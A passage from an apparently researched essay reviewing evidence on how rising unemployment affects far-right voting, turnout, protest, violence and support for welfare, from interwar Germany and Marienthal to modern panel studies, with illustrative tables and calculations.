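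The best-known result is that far-right parties' vote share rises by 30% of its earlier level after a financial crisis. These parties won about 6% of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis, so the gain is about two percentage points. Simpler methods give larger gains. The average share in the five years after a crisis was about 10%, and a regression comparing those years with all others puts the gain at 4.9 points.

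The table shows the estimated change in the far-right share five years after the peak. A recession without a financial crisis counts as deep if output fell faster than in the average financial recession.

| Kind of recession | 1919–2014 | 1919–1938 | 1950–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a financial crisis | +32.8% | +38.1% | +35.6% |
| Ordinary | +7.5% | +22.4% | +8.6% (could be chance) |
| Deep, without a financial crisis | +11.6% (could be chance) | +25.6% | +28.9% (could be chance) |

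An ordinary recession raised the far right's vote share by 7.5%, or about 0.45 points on a share of 6%. If such a recession raises unemployment by about two points, the far right gains roughly 0.2 points of the vote for each point of unemployment. That is at the bottom of the 0.2 to 0.4 range that Algan and colleagues found for the far right in European regions, so two very different methods both give a small effect.

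The comparison with deep recessions is less conclusive than the paper's abstract suggests. For the first four years after the peak, the far right gained almost nothing in deep recessions without a banking crisis. By the fifth year, the post-war estimate was a gain of 28.9%, not far below the figure for financial crises, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 78%. There may have been too few of these recessions to measure their effect. In the 1920s and 1930s, all three kinds of recession helped the far right, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

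Funke and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. In Norway, for example, which had a banking crisis in 1987, the right-wing populist Progress Party rose from 3.7% of the vote in 1985 to 13% in 1989. Funke and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several reasons why financial crises might be different. Voters may excuse a recession that follows an oil shock or a war, but see a banking crash as an avoidable failure. Bank bailouts are unpopular, and creditors and debtors may fight harder over the losses. If blame explains the difference, the cause of a downturn could matter as much as its size.

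The gains build up slowly, from 8% in the first year to 33% in the fifth, partly because the data repeat each country's last election result until it votes again. The far-right gain then shrinks to about 20% or less by the tenth year, and from the ninth year on it could be due to chance. The rise in the number of parties in parliament lasts longest, about a decade.

These data are little help in judging the political effects of a rise in unemployment without a recession. Funke and colleagues dated recessions by output, so a period like 2023–25 in the United States, when unemployment rose but output kept growing, would not count as one.

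### Depth and duration in the 1930s

The most extreme cases come from the period between the world wars. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939, relating economic growth to the vote for fascist and other far-right parties that wanted to replace the political system.

Slow growth in the year or two before an election had no reliable link with the far-right vote, but growth over the previous three, four or five years did. The researchers conclude that societies can generally withstand one bad shock, but that some people turn to extreme solutions when the bad news continues. The length of a downturn may therefore matter as much as its depth.

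Even then, the effects were modest. Among countries that already had a far-right vote, a 12.65-percentage-point fall in three-year growth went with a 1.75-point gain in the far-right vote share. If the effect is proportional, a five-point fall, closer to an ordinary recession, would go with a gain of about 0.7 points. In Germany, three-year growth went from +18.1% in 1928 to −15.8% in 1932, which by the same estimate would add 4.7 points. But the far-right vote there rose by 40 points, or by 19 if two older nationalist and conservative parties count as far right throughout.

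The effect also depended heavily on whether a country had been a democracy before 1914. In those that had, the far-right vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points after 1929 and had almost no link with growth. In the others the link was much stronger, and the German slump accounts for a gain of 7.8 points. Most of today's rich democracies are old, so if this pattern still holds, the interwar averages overstate what a slump would do to them.

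Communist parties did not gain from slow growth in these data, which is surprising because recent European evidence suggests that the radical left does gain. De Bromhead and colleagues explain this partly by the communist movement's strategy after 1928, when Moscow's policy of treating social democrats as the main enemy ruled out alliances with them.

### Where the German unemployed went

The unemployed were not the main source of votes for the Nazi Party, whose rise people usually have in mind when they fear the political effects of unemployment. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King et al., 2008) estimated how each occupational group voted between 1924 and 1933.

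There were no reliable surveys and the ballot was secret, so researchers had to work from totals for 681 areas. If 635 people in an area voted for the Nazis and 247 people were domestic employees, then between 0 and 247 domestic employees voted for the Nazis. Such limits are often wide, but they differ between areas, and a statistical model can combine them to find the most likely voting pattern.

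In July 1932, the Nazis won 31.1% of eligible voters. The unemployed supported them less than average. When they turned against the government, they mainly chose the Communists or, in Protestant areas, the Social Democrats. Blue-collar and white-collar workers in Protestant areas voted Nazi at close to the average rate. Support was far above average among self-employed people such as shopkeepers, artisans and small farmers, and, in Protestant areas, among domestic workers and people who helped in family businesses. King and colleagues call these groups the working poor. The slump had cut their incomes, but they ran little risk of unemployment, so promises of welfare for the jobless did not attract them.

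These estimates are uncertain because the researchers had to estimate 30 unknown figures from 11 known totals in each area, and they had unemployment data only for 1933. They also could not explain why self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment voted so strongly for the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party. Still, the general pattern fits later studies, which have found that most of the people who change their vote in a downturn still have work, and that people who lose their jobs tend to move left if they change their vote at all.

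The number of unemployed people in Germany rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932, according to *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021). In a workforce of about 32 million, that is a rise of roughly 13 percentage points, more than six times a small rise of two points. Germany also lost more than a quarter of its national output between 1929 and 1932.

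Mass unemployment alone was not enough to radicalise elections either. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues point out that the United States also had very high unemployment in the 1930s without this happening.

### Budget cuts and bank failures

The German government's austerity may explain part of the difference. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree during the slump. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities over four elections from 1930 to 1933. Where austerity was one standard deviation more severe, the Nazi vote share was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher.

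Poverty might have led to both deeper cuts and more Nazi votes in a district. To reduce this problem, the study accounted for local unemployment, wages and output. It also compared neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, where the economy was similar but budgets differed. Deeper cuts were still linked to more Nazi votes. Where health spending fell further, mortality rose more and the Nazi vote grew more, which suggests that the cuts increased Nazi support partly by causing hardship.

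Bank failures had a separate effect. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, 2022) studies the 1931 collapse of Danatbank, a large bank that lent to firms all over Germany. In cities that depended heavily on the bank, incomes fell 6 to 8 percentage points more than the average fall of 14 points, and the Nazis' vote share rose up to 2.5 points more between 1930 and 1932. Their national share rose by about 20 points over those years, so the bank's failure explains a small part of the rise.

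Danatbank and Dresdner Bank both collapsed, but the Nazis gained few additional votes in the cities that depended on Dresdner, which their propaganda had not targeted, according to *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*. Danatbank's failure increased the Nazi vote more in cities with a history of antisemitism. Similar losses therefore affected voting differently, depending on whether a party had already given people someone to blame.

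### Three possible shapes

Applying any of this to a small rise in unemployment requires assuming how votes change as unemployment rises. If the relation is proportional, each extra point of unemployment adds the same number of votes. If there is a threshold, votes don't change until the rise passes some limit. If the relation accelerates, each extra point adds more votes than the one before.

The table gives an example of each for the radical vote. In all three, radical parties gain ten points of the vote after a ten-point rise in unemployment, in line with the estimate of about one point of votes per point of unemployment in European regions. The examples differ only in how that gain is spread over the rise.

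| Shape | Rule in this example | 1-point rise | 2-point rise | 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 point of votes per point of unemployment | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Threshold | Nothing for the first 5 points, then 2 per point | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Accelerating | One-tenth of the square of the rise | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 |

These shapes cannot be told apart using evidence from Greece and Spain alone. Choosing the wrong one could make the estimated effect of a two-point rise in unemployment wrong by as much as two points of the vote, which is a lot for a small party and can decide a close election.

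Several findings suggest that the political effects of a downturn begin only past some threshold, or grow faster as it deepens. Funke and colleagues found little effect after ordinary recessions, and Algan and colleagues' estimate for European regions halved when they dropped the quarter of regions with the steepest rises in unemployment. But when de Bromhead and colleagues added the square of growth to their equation, its coefficient was negative. Taken at face value, this means that each further fall in output added fewer far-right votes than the one before. The coefficient was significant in the smaller sets of elections but not in the full set, and a separate test that allowed booms and slumps to have different effects was inconclusive.

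A threshold may also come from the party system rather than from voters. A country without a far-right party has no far-right vote to grow, however angry people are. In the interwar data, far-right parties gained 7.5 points after 1929 where they already had seats in parliament and 1.3 points where they did not. Election rules can also create a threshold, turning a proportional effect on votes into a sudden jump in power. If a party needs 5% of the vote to enter a parliament of 600 members, going from 4% to 6% takes it from no seats to about 36.

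### Why the data can hardly tell them apart

Elections are noisy, and the three shapes predict nearly the same result for small rises. Suppose that the radical vote moves up or down by about four points between elections for reasons unrelated to unemployment, such as scandals and new leaders. (Four is an assumption, chosen for illustration.) Researchers want to compare elections after a two-point rise with elections after no rise, and to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of elections they need in each group is

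$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 4}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the difference they are looking for, in points of the vote.

| Question | Difference $d$ | Elections needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional or threshold? | 2.0 | 63 |
| Proportional or accelerating? | 1.6 | 98 |
| Accelerating or threshold? | 0.4 | 1,568 |

Funke and colleagues' data cover 827 elections over 140 years, but only some of them followed a rise in unemployment of about two points. Regional data provide many more observations, but regions of one country share the same campaign and leaders, so a hundred regions provide much less information than a hundred separate elections would. When the European regions with the steepest rises are excluded, the margin of error for the estimated effect of a two-point rise includes the predictions of all three shapes.

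Errors in measuring unemployment can also make a proportional relation look like a threshold, because they pull estimates towards zero, and more strongly when the true changes are small. If errors are typically one point and true rises typically vary by four, the estimate will be about 94% of the real effect, because 16/(16 + 1) is 0.94. If researchers keep only places where true rises vary by one point, the estimate will be 1/(1 + 1), or half, of the real effect, even if every point of unemployment has the same effect on votes. Errors in regional averages over several years are probably smaller than one point, so they are unlikely to explain the whole drop in the European estimate, but they could explain some of it.

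Medium-sized rises in unemployment would be the best test of which relation holds. In the example above, a five-point rise adds 5 points to the radical vote under the proportional relation, 2.5 under the accelerating one and none under the threshold. Rises of that size are fairly common in regions, but at the national level they usually come with a recession, a banking crisis or budget cuts, any of which could affect votes independently of unemployment.

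### Votes against the government and votes for extremists

Governments may lose votes in mild downturns even if radical parties gain only in deep crises. A voter who is unhappy with the economy can choose the mainstream opposition at little risk, and may turn to a radical party only after the opposition has also held office and failed. That would fit the finding that radical parties gained in the 1930s after three bad years but not after one.

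The next table combines two earlier assumptions. The government loses one point of vote share for each point that unemployment rises, the high end of the range for small rises, and radical parties gain as in the accelerating example. The mainstream opposition gets the rest.

| Rise in unemployment | Government loses | Radical parties gain | Mainstream opposition gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
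| 2 points | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 points | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | 10 | 10 | 0 |

These numbers are only an example, but they fit Matakos and Xefteris's claim that mild recessions help mainstream parties and large ones help outsiders.

Funke and colleagues found that the government's vote share after ordinary recessions since 1950 never moved by as much as 1% of its level, while after financial crises it fell by about 9% in the second year. Their result for ordinary recessions doesn't count against economic voting, because they counted the votes of whichever parties governed *after* each election. If a governing party falls from 52% to 48% and the opposition takes over with 52%, their measure shows no change. They designed it to show how much support governments have after a crisis, and say that how voters punish incumbents was not their main interest. The studies of economic voting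 also don't count against their result for the far right.

In a two-party system, a radical may win the nomination of a mainstream party. If that candidate leads the opposition when unemployment rises by two points, an ordinary swing against the government could be enough to put them in office.

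## Do people who lose their jobs protest, or withdraw from politics?

Most people who lose their jobs do not protest. They tend to lose interest in politics, and those who lose work young may vote less for years afterwards. Yet rising unemployment sometimes increases turnout or protest. This can happen because people who still have jobs also react, and because politicians and organisers can turn private worry into anger at the government. There is less evidence on violence, and it is more contradictory.

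### A town without work

In 1931, Austrian Social Democrats were arguing about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. According to Marcus, in *Austria*, their leader, Otto Bauer, suggested that a group of young researchers find out by studying Marienthal, a textile village near Vienna whose only factory had closed. Clavey (2019) points out in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins.

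The village of Marienthal was a good test because its workers had been very active before they lost their jobs. *Marienthal*, the 1933 book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes a strike in 1890 that soldiers put down, repeated stoppages after the First World War, and a national textile strike in 1925 that the whole workforce joined. The spinning mills shut in July 1929 and the looms in February 1930. To avoid looking like reporters, the researchers ran a sewing class and a free medical clinic, handed out clothes, and joined the local political groups.

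*An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) found very little revolutionary spirit in a village where only about 80 of some 1,500 people had work. People left their political organisations even when membership was free, and did not read newspapers even when they got them for nothing. Loans from the free library halved. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by 60% between 1929 and 1931, although the unemployed could buy it cheaply (McMurry, 1933). But each year, more villagers denounced one another to the authorities.

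Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers into three groups by attitude:

| Group | Share of villagers | Average monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still optimistic and making plans | 14% | 34 schillings |
| Resigned: had cut their wants until life was just bearable | 47% | 30 schillings |
| Broken: had given up on the present and the future | 39% | 23 schillings |

Relief payments shrank the longer a person was out of work, so he expected more people to move from the second group to the third.

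Marienthal is better evidence about deep crises than about small rises in unemployment. The researchers did not compare the village's politics with those of a similar village that still had a working factory. Lazarsfeld, one of the researchers, wanted further studies of places where the unemployed lived alongside people with jobs. Some historians also suspect that middle-class observers overlooked protest by the unemployed in this period, so there may have been protest in Marienthal that the book does not mention.

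### Scars that last for years

Modern studies follow individuals over time and look for "scars", meaning effects that remain after a person has found work again. Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff (2017), in *Off to a Bad Start*, used a German panel survey and found that unemployment in early adulthood slowed the growth of political interest, but unemployment later in life had no such effect. People who had been unemployed when young were less interested in politics and participated less in the long run.

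*Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation* (Österman and Brännlund, 2023) used official Swedish records of who voted in nine elections between 1970 and 2018. It found that unemployment modestly reduced turnout, mostly among young people.

The most detailed estimates by age are British. *Doubly disadvantaged* (Azzollini, 2023) used household surveys from 1991 to 2020 to compare people who had been unemployed with similar people who never had been, and with their own earlier behaviour. Past unemployment lowered turnout by about 5% of a standard deviation on average and 21% at age 20. The effect was weak or absent after 35. The first spell of unemployment mattered most, and its effect lasted up to five years for people under 35.

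These figures are easier to judge in percentage points. When a share $p$ of people vote, the standard deviation of voting is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Assuming for illustration that 70% of people vote, the standard deviation of turnout is about 0.46. The average scar is then about 2.3 percentage points of turnout, and the scar at age 20 is nearly 10 points.

One explanation is that people form political habits early in life, and that work helps them do so because colleagues talk about politics and unions encourage members to vote. The Swedish results fit this, because the effect was smaller for people whose former colleagues mostly voted. *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment*, a study of Swiss households from 2002 to 2023, found the same age difference in trust in other people. Unemployment in youth caused a lasting loss of trust, but unemployment in mid-life did not.

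Lower turnout among people who lose their jobs would hardly change the result of an election soon after a small rise in unemployment. A two-point rise would put 7.4 million Americans out of work during a year. If each became 2.3 points less likely to vote, about 170,000 votes would be lost out of 150 million. Even if all of them were 20 years old, an age at which the effect is larger, the loss would be about 700,000. The effect on turnout grows over time, as people who missed their first elections vote less in later ones. A hiring freeze mainly hurts people starting their careers, so it would reduce future turnout more than its effect on the unemployment rate would suggest.

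*From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024), a master's thesis on Norway, contradicts the general picture. It uses official voting and employment records for nearly a million people in the elections of 2015, 2017 and 2019. In the 2019 local elections, turnout was 25 percentage points lower among the unemployed than among people with jobs. But when Grøtting compared the same people across elections, being unemployed in the month of the election raised their chance of voting by 2.1 points. Unemployment in the two years before the election raised it by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

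So the whole 25-point gap came from other differences between the two groups. Grøtting's monthly records also show whether someone was out of work at the time of the election, which the yearly data in earlier studies cannot. But her data leave out people under 25, for whom the British effect is largest, and Norway may differ from Britain. Her result is a good reason to doubt that unemployment keeps middle-aged people from voting, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has a lasting effect on people in their late teens and early twenties.

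### Why turnout can rise when unemployment does

Burden and Wichowsky (2014), in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, also found that higher unemployment in American counties increased voter turnout and that Republican candidates suffered most. They argue that a worsening economy prompts worried citizens to speak up. Closer races did not explain the higher turnout.

*Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout* (Charles and Stephens, 2012) found a similar result by studying local economic growth. It used county election results from 1969 to 2000 and compared each county with its own past and with other counties in the same state. Its instrument was the oil shocks of the 1970s and early 1980s, which created jobs in counties that produced oil, gas or coal. When a county's earnings or employment rose by 10%, turnout in elections for governor fell by 3 to 4%. Turnout also fell in elections for the Senate,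 the House and state legislatures, but not in presidential elections.

Older studies had found that prosperity raises turnout, and researchers who copied their methods got the same result. When the researchers compared each county with its own past, they found that prosperity lowered turnout. The results differed because places with good jobs also have higher turnout for other reasons, such as education.

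Charles and Stephens's explanation is that people who work more have less time to follow the news. This matters little in a presidential race, which people hear about anyway, but more in a race for the state legislature. Two findings support this explanation. When work was plentiful, more people voted for president but left the House race on the same ballot blank, which the time it takes to get to the polls can't explain. Americans who moved into work also used the media less and knew less about politics. According to research they cite, unemployed Americans watched television for 201 minutes on a weekday, compared with 106 minutes for employed Americans.

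The unemployed in Marienthal had more free time but read less. Free time may therefore help people follow politics only if they have not already given up on it, and fewer people may have given up where unemployment is mild and short.

A two-point rise in unemployment reduces employment by about 2%, a fifth of the change that Charles and Stephens describe. If their estimate also holds for job losses, turnout in a governor's race would rise by less than 1%. Large numbers of new voters are also unlikely to register. In a master's thesis, *Recessions and Registrations*, Hurly (2026) found no measurable change in voter registration in Ohio counties between 2000 and 2024 after local downturns or mass-layoff notices. Ohio voters must register at least 30 days before an election, so unregistered people who become interested after that cannot vote.

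The results for individuals and for counties can both be true. In a county with 100,000 citizens of voting age and a labour force of 65,000, a two-point rise in unemployment would put 1,300 more people out of work. If each became three points less likely to vote, the county would lose 39 votes. If the other 98,700 became 0.2 points more likely to vote, it would gain 197, so turnout would rise even though the newly unemployed voted less. The losses could easily exceed the gains instead, which may be why turnout fell slightly after American mass layoffs and, by some estimates, in European regions where unemployment rose.

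### When the unemployed get angry

Whether unemployed people vote seems to depend partly on how high unemployment is around them. Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (2012) reported on a study that compared Americans who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election with those who lost theirs in the four weeks after. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the first was out of work on election day. Job loss lowered turnout in states with low unemployment and raised it in states with high unemployment. Azzollini found something similar in an earlier European study, which INET Oxford summarised. In areas with low unemployment, people who had been unemployed were 13% less likely to vote than people who never had been, compared with only 6% less likely in areas with mass unemployment. He thinks this is because unemployment carries more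 stigma when few others are out of work.

The political scientists Aytaç, Rau and Stokes have a more political explanation. They argue that losing a job makes people sad and ashamed, which leads them to withdraw, while anger makes them more likely to take part. When unemployment is high, candidates running against the government talk about it and blame the people in power, which gives the unemployed someone to be angry with. These candidates focus on other issues when unemployment is low. Bill Clinton used the word "jobs" thirteen times when he accepted his nomination in 1992, with unemployment at about 7.5%. Bob Dole used it twice when he accepted his in 1996, with unemployment under 6%.

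They tested the idea on US census surveys covering twenty national elections from 1974 to 2014. In eighteen of them, the unemployed reported voting significantly less than similar people with jobs. The gap was 7.6 points in 1982, when unemployment was the highest of the period, and 7.0 points in 2000, when it was the lowest. But in 1982, people who had been out of work for eleven to fourteen weeks were 3.8 points more likely to vote than people who had just lost their jobs. In 2000 that difference was only 1.1 points and could have been due to chance.

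This recovery appeared in nearly every election held with unemployment above 5.7% and in none held below it. If that pattern holds, a rise from 4% to 5% in the United States would leave the unemployed discouraged from voting, while a rise to 6% would just reach the level at which they start to return to the polls. I would not rely heavily on the exact threshold, because it is based on twenty elections and the exceptions include 2008 and 2012, when unemployment was high but this recovery did not appear.

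An experiment by the same researchers suggests that blaming politicians for unemployment makes unemployed people more willing to vote. In October 2016, they randomly divided 750 unemployed Americans into three groups. One group read nothing, another read a story about a woman struggling to find work, and the third read the story and a text blaming politicians for unemployment. The story alone made people feel less guilty but no more likely to say they would vote, so easing guilt does not seem to be enough. The blame text made people angrier and raised their stated intention to vote by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or half a point among those who had not voted in 2012. In a separate pilot with 810 people who had jobs, the blame text had no effect on anger or plans to vote.

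People who say they will vote don't always do so, and a single text is a weak substitute for a campaign. Still, the experiment suggests that a small rise in unemployment could mobilise the jobless if politicians made it an issue.

### Who is ready to protest

Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Grievances and Political Protest*, used European surveys from 2006 to 2012, before and after the financial crisis, to separate people whose economic position was bad from people whose prospects were getting worse. Long-standing disadvantage made people less likely to protest, while declining prospects made them more likely to. Earlier studies had often mixed the two, which would explain their conflicting results.

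A rise in unemployment worsens prospects for many more people than it puts out of work, so this result suggests that small rises could produce some protest. It also matches the finding that European voters responded to the change in unemployment, not its level. The surrounding politics mattered too, since even disadvantaged people took part where a lot of organised protest was already under way.

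*The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (Campante and Chor, 2014) used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and found that educated people who earned less than others with their background and schooling were more likely to join protests. Across countries, rising education combined with a weak economy went with more frequent changes of government. Campante and Chor had in mind the Arab Spring, the uprisings of 2010 and 2011 in countries where schooling had expanded much faster than good jobs. Many educated people with relatively low earnings have some work, so their numbers could grow while the unemployment rate barely moved.

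### Budget cuts and unrest

The longest record of unrest comes from a study of government spending, *Austerity and Anarchy*, in which Ponticelli and Voth counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries from 1919 to 2008.

| Change in government spending | Incidents per country per year |
|---|---|
| Rising | Fewer than 1.5 |
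| Cuts of 1% of national output or more | Nearly 2 |
| Cuts of 5% or more | More than 3 |

Spending cuts of at least 1% went with about a third more unrest, and cuts of at least 5% with at least twice as much. Ponticelli and Voth checked whether a bad economy explained both the cuts and the unrest, and concluded that it was not the main reason. Democracies and dictatorships reacted in much the same way, but there was less unrest where courts and parliaments placed more limits on the government.

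The count gives a demonstration the same weight as an assassination, so an increase from 1.5 to 2 may mean one more march every other year. The increase is also weak evidence about the effect of unemployment by itself, because governments usually spend more when unemployment goes up by a point or two, as more people claim benefits. The risk of unrest would come later, if a government cut spending while people were still out of work. That would fit the gains that the Nazis and, more recently, populist parties made where budget cuts hurt most.

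### Does unemployment lead to violence?

Some people warn that AI job losses could lead to violence, usually because they think people without work have less to lose. Aid programmes in war zones have often relied on the same idea, creating jobs so that young men would not join insurgents.

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2011) compared unemployment with the number of insurgent attacks in different areas of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Areas with more unemployment had fewer attacks on government and allied forces, and unemployment had no clear link with attacks that killed civilians. The researchers suggest that checkpoints and other security measures may reduce both violence and jobs, or that people in poor areas are more willing to sell information about insurgents to the army. The pattern counts against the simple theory that unemployment supplies the fighters,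 but if the first explanation is right, it does not mean that unemployment makes a place peaceful.

In Germany, by contrast, states recorded more right-wing crimes when and where unemployment was higher, according to police records from the late 1990s analysed in *Unemployment and Right-Wing Extremist Crime* (Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller, 2011). The former communist East had far more of these crimes per person than the West, and differences in unemployment accounted for most of the gap. The link was much stronger for non-violent offences than for violent ones.

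These two studies measure different kinds of violence. An insurgency needs an organisation, weapons and local support, while a few young men can attack a hostel for asylum seekers on their own. The German study is a better guide to what might happen in a rich democracy, but unemployment in the East was roughly twice as high as in the West, a gap several times larger than a two-point rise. The state-level figures also cannot show whether the offenders were out of work.

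### The jobless, or others on their behalf?

The unemployed have sometimes protested in large numbers, usually with help. In the United States during the Great Depression, local groups called Unemployed Councils organised marches and demanded relief. The Communist Party was the main force behind them, according to Evergreen State College's *The Chicago Unemployed Movement's Protests for Food and Housing*. The councils existed in about 340 cities and towns in 1932 and claimed 150,000 members in 1933. Many non-members also joined their demonstrations. The movement stopped evictions and won higher relief payments, even though many of the jobless blamed themselves for their unemployment.

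About 13 million Americans were unemployed in 1933, so the claimed membership was a little over 1% of them. A two-point rise in unemployment today would put 3.4 million more people out of work. If the same share of them organised, the movement would have about 40,000 members nationwide, enough to fill a square in Washington and get on the news. A much larger protest movement would have to draw on workers who fear losing their jobs, and on the unions and parties that already represent them.

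## Does losing a job change what people want the government to do?

People who lose their jobs seldom protest, but most studies find that they become more supportive of government help for the unemployed, sometimes much more. In the United States and Sweden, this increase faded once people found work, and it has rarely affected how they vote. People who keep their jobs may become less supportive, as employed Americans did after 2008.

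Most of these studies measure attitudes to existing benefits. Wanting more generous unemployment pay is very different from making the punitive demands of a backlash. The studies can show whether job loss makes people want more from the state, but a party or an organised group has to turn that wish into a radical demand.

### The same Americans before and after the crisis

A single survey can't show whether unemployment makes people favour welfare spending or whether the people most likely to lose their jobs already favoured it. For *Explaining Social Policy Preferences* (2013), Margalit avoided this problem by interviewing the same national sample of Americans four times between July 2007 and March 2011, so he had a record of their opinions from before the financial crisis.

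Margalit found that losing a job made a person 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to support more welfare spending. A large fall in household income had a much smaller effect. Margalit also checked opinions that job loss should not affect, such as views on global warming, and found no comparable change.

Republicans and independents changed their minds about welfare spending far more than Democrats did. Democrats' existing support for welfare, which may have left them little room to become more supportive, did not fully explain the gap. Margalit guesses that Democrats who opposed welfare spending before the crisis probably held that view strongly, because they already disagreed with their party.

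Their support fell again as they found new jobs, and this happened more often among people on the right. Margalit concludes that they were responding to an immediate need and had not changed their political outlook.

Over the same four years, the public as a whole became less willing to help the needy and the unemployed. Support for such help fell among Democrats and independents, and most sharply among Republicans. Margalit thinks people worried more about the budget deficit and future taxes than about the safety net.

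After a two-point rise in unemployment, the extra people out of work would be too few to outweigh a one-point fall in support for welfare spending among everyone else. They would make up about 1.3% of American adults at any one time. If each became 25 points more likely to support welfare spending, national support would rise by about a third of a point. If the change in their views outlasted unemployment, the rise would be about 0.7 points, counting everyone who had been out of work during the year, about 7.4 million people.

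### How large is the effect?

Sweden's election researchers interview the same people at two successive elections. Martén (2016), in *Essays on Politics, Law, and Economics*, used 3,334 of these pairs of interviews from 1991 to 2010. About 3% of the people, roughly 100, had lost a job between their two interviews.

| Question | Scale | Change after losing a job |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a bad idea to reduce social benefits? | 1 to 5 | +0.34 |
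| Should the state avoid cutting support to citizens? | 1 to 4 | +0.17 (marginally significant) |
| Opinion of the Social Democrats, the largest left-wing party | 11 points | +0.47 |
| Opinion of the Moderates, the largest right-wing party | 11 points | −0.79 |
| Voted for a left-wing party | Share of people | +2.3 points (could be chance) |

The changes in the first two rows are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which Martén considers substantial. They are probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the American figures, because the two studies handle earlier opinions differently. In simplified form, Margalit estimated

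$$y_2 = a + b\,y_1 + c\,J + e$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are a person's support for welfare in two successive interviews, $J$ is 1 if the person lost a job in between, $c$ is the effect of losing it and $e$ is everything unexplained. Martén estimated

$$y_2 - y_1 = a + c\,J + e$$

If people who lose their jobs have always been half a point more favourable to welfare than others, and nobody changes their mind, Martén's subtraction correctly gives an effect of zero. Margalit's equation would wrongly give an effect of about 0.2 points, because $b$ is about 0.6 and so only 0.3 of the half-point carries over from one interview to the next.

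When Martén applied Margalit's method to the Swedish data, the estimated effect grew by almost 50%. If the American estimate is too high by the same proportion, the true effect would be about 15 to 17 points instead of 22 to 25, which is still a big change of opinion for one event.

### Need, or a lesson learned?

Martén describes two ways losing a job could change someone's opinion. The first is self-interest, where unemployed people want benefits because they need them and lose interest when they no longer do. The second is learning, where someone who has been laid off may decide that poverty is due more to bad luck than to laziness. That belief should last even after they find a new job.

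Her results favour self-interest as the explanation. People who found work moved back towards their old opinions, although this was statistically clear for only one of her two questions on benefits. Job loss also changed opinions mainly among people with high incomes, who had the most to lose because Swedish unemployment benefits replaced a smaller share of their pay.

Other European studies differ on how long the effect lasts, and even on whether it exists. *How Unemployment Experience Affects Support for the Welfare State* (Naumann, Buss and Bähr, 2016) followed Dutch people from 2008 to 2013. Those who lost a job became more supportive of public unemployment benefits and stayed that way after finding a new one, while their views on pensions and health care did not change. This could be learning, or self-interest in people who now know that they might lose a job again. But *Support for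 the welfare state over the life course* (Naumann, 2023), which used a German panel, found no effect in the year of the job loss or in the three years after it.

The pandemic helped researchers separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing income. Several European governments paid firms to keep employing people who worked fewer hours or none. In Germany, these workers got roughly the same share of their old pay as people on unemployment benefit, but they had a job to return to. *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola, Naumann and Marzec, 2025) found that Germans who lost their jobs became more supportive of help for the unemployed, while the views of those on the job-retention scheme changed no more than those of people who had worked throughout. Surveys from France, Italy and Britain showed a similar pattern.

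So the loss of pay is probably not the main reason people change their minds. That fits the small effects of falling income in the American and Swedish studies. Zola and colleagues suggest that people who lose their jobs may fear future hardship more, meet other unemployed people, or come to see the unemployed as more deserving, but they did not find out which matters most.

Support for the unemployed also rose temporarily among German workers generally, whereas it fell in the United States after 2008. One possible reason is that nobody could blame people for losing work in a lockdown. In 2008, many voters also came to see public debt as the problem. For people who keep their jobs, the cause of job losses may therefore matter as much as the number.

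### Opinions on benefits and general ideology

People who change their minds about benefits do not seem to change their politics much. Wiertz and Rodon (2021), in *Frozen or malleable*, found in Dutch data from 2007 to 2016 that people moved slightly to the left after losing a job. The shift was about 0.2 on a scale from 1 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right), according to Burton-Cartledge (2019), in *Many would have you believe the working class is reactionary*. It was larger among people whose household income dropped sharply or who had few savings. It lasted for a time even among those who found work, then wore off. People who lost a job were no more likely to vote for left-wing parties.

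British evidence is similar. Upward and Wright found that people who had lost a job agreed slightly less with right-wing ideas, though not in every period after the loss. Yet their support for left-wing parties fell by about 1.4 points one to three years afterwards, and more of them supported no party. They were more hostile to the European Union than other people, but they had been before the job loss too, and it added little to their hostility.

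The Swedish result on votes is uncertain because it is based on only about 100 people who lost their jobs. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 7-point fall in the left's vote to an 11-point rise. Still, there is no clear evidence in any of the three countries that people who want more help from the state then vote for the parties that promise it.

Economic hardship does not push every opinion to the left. Among white American men, job loss has been associated with stronger opposition to unauthorised immigration. But *Automation and political realignment* (2025) tested the hypothesis that British workers in routine jobs, which machines can most easily take over, became more authoritarian between 1991 and 2008, and found no significant increase.

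### Votes on actual policies

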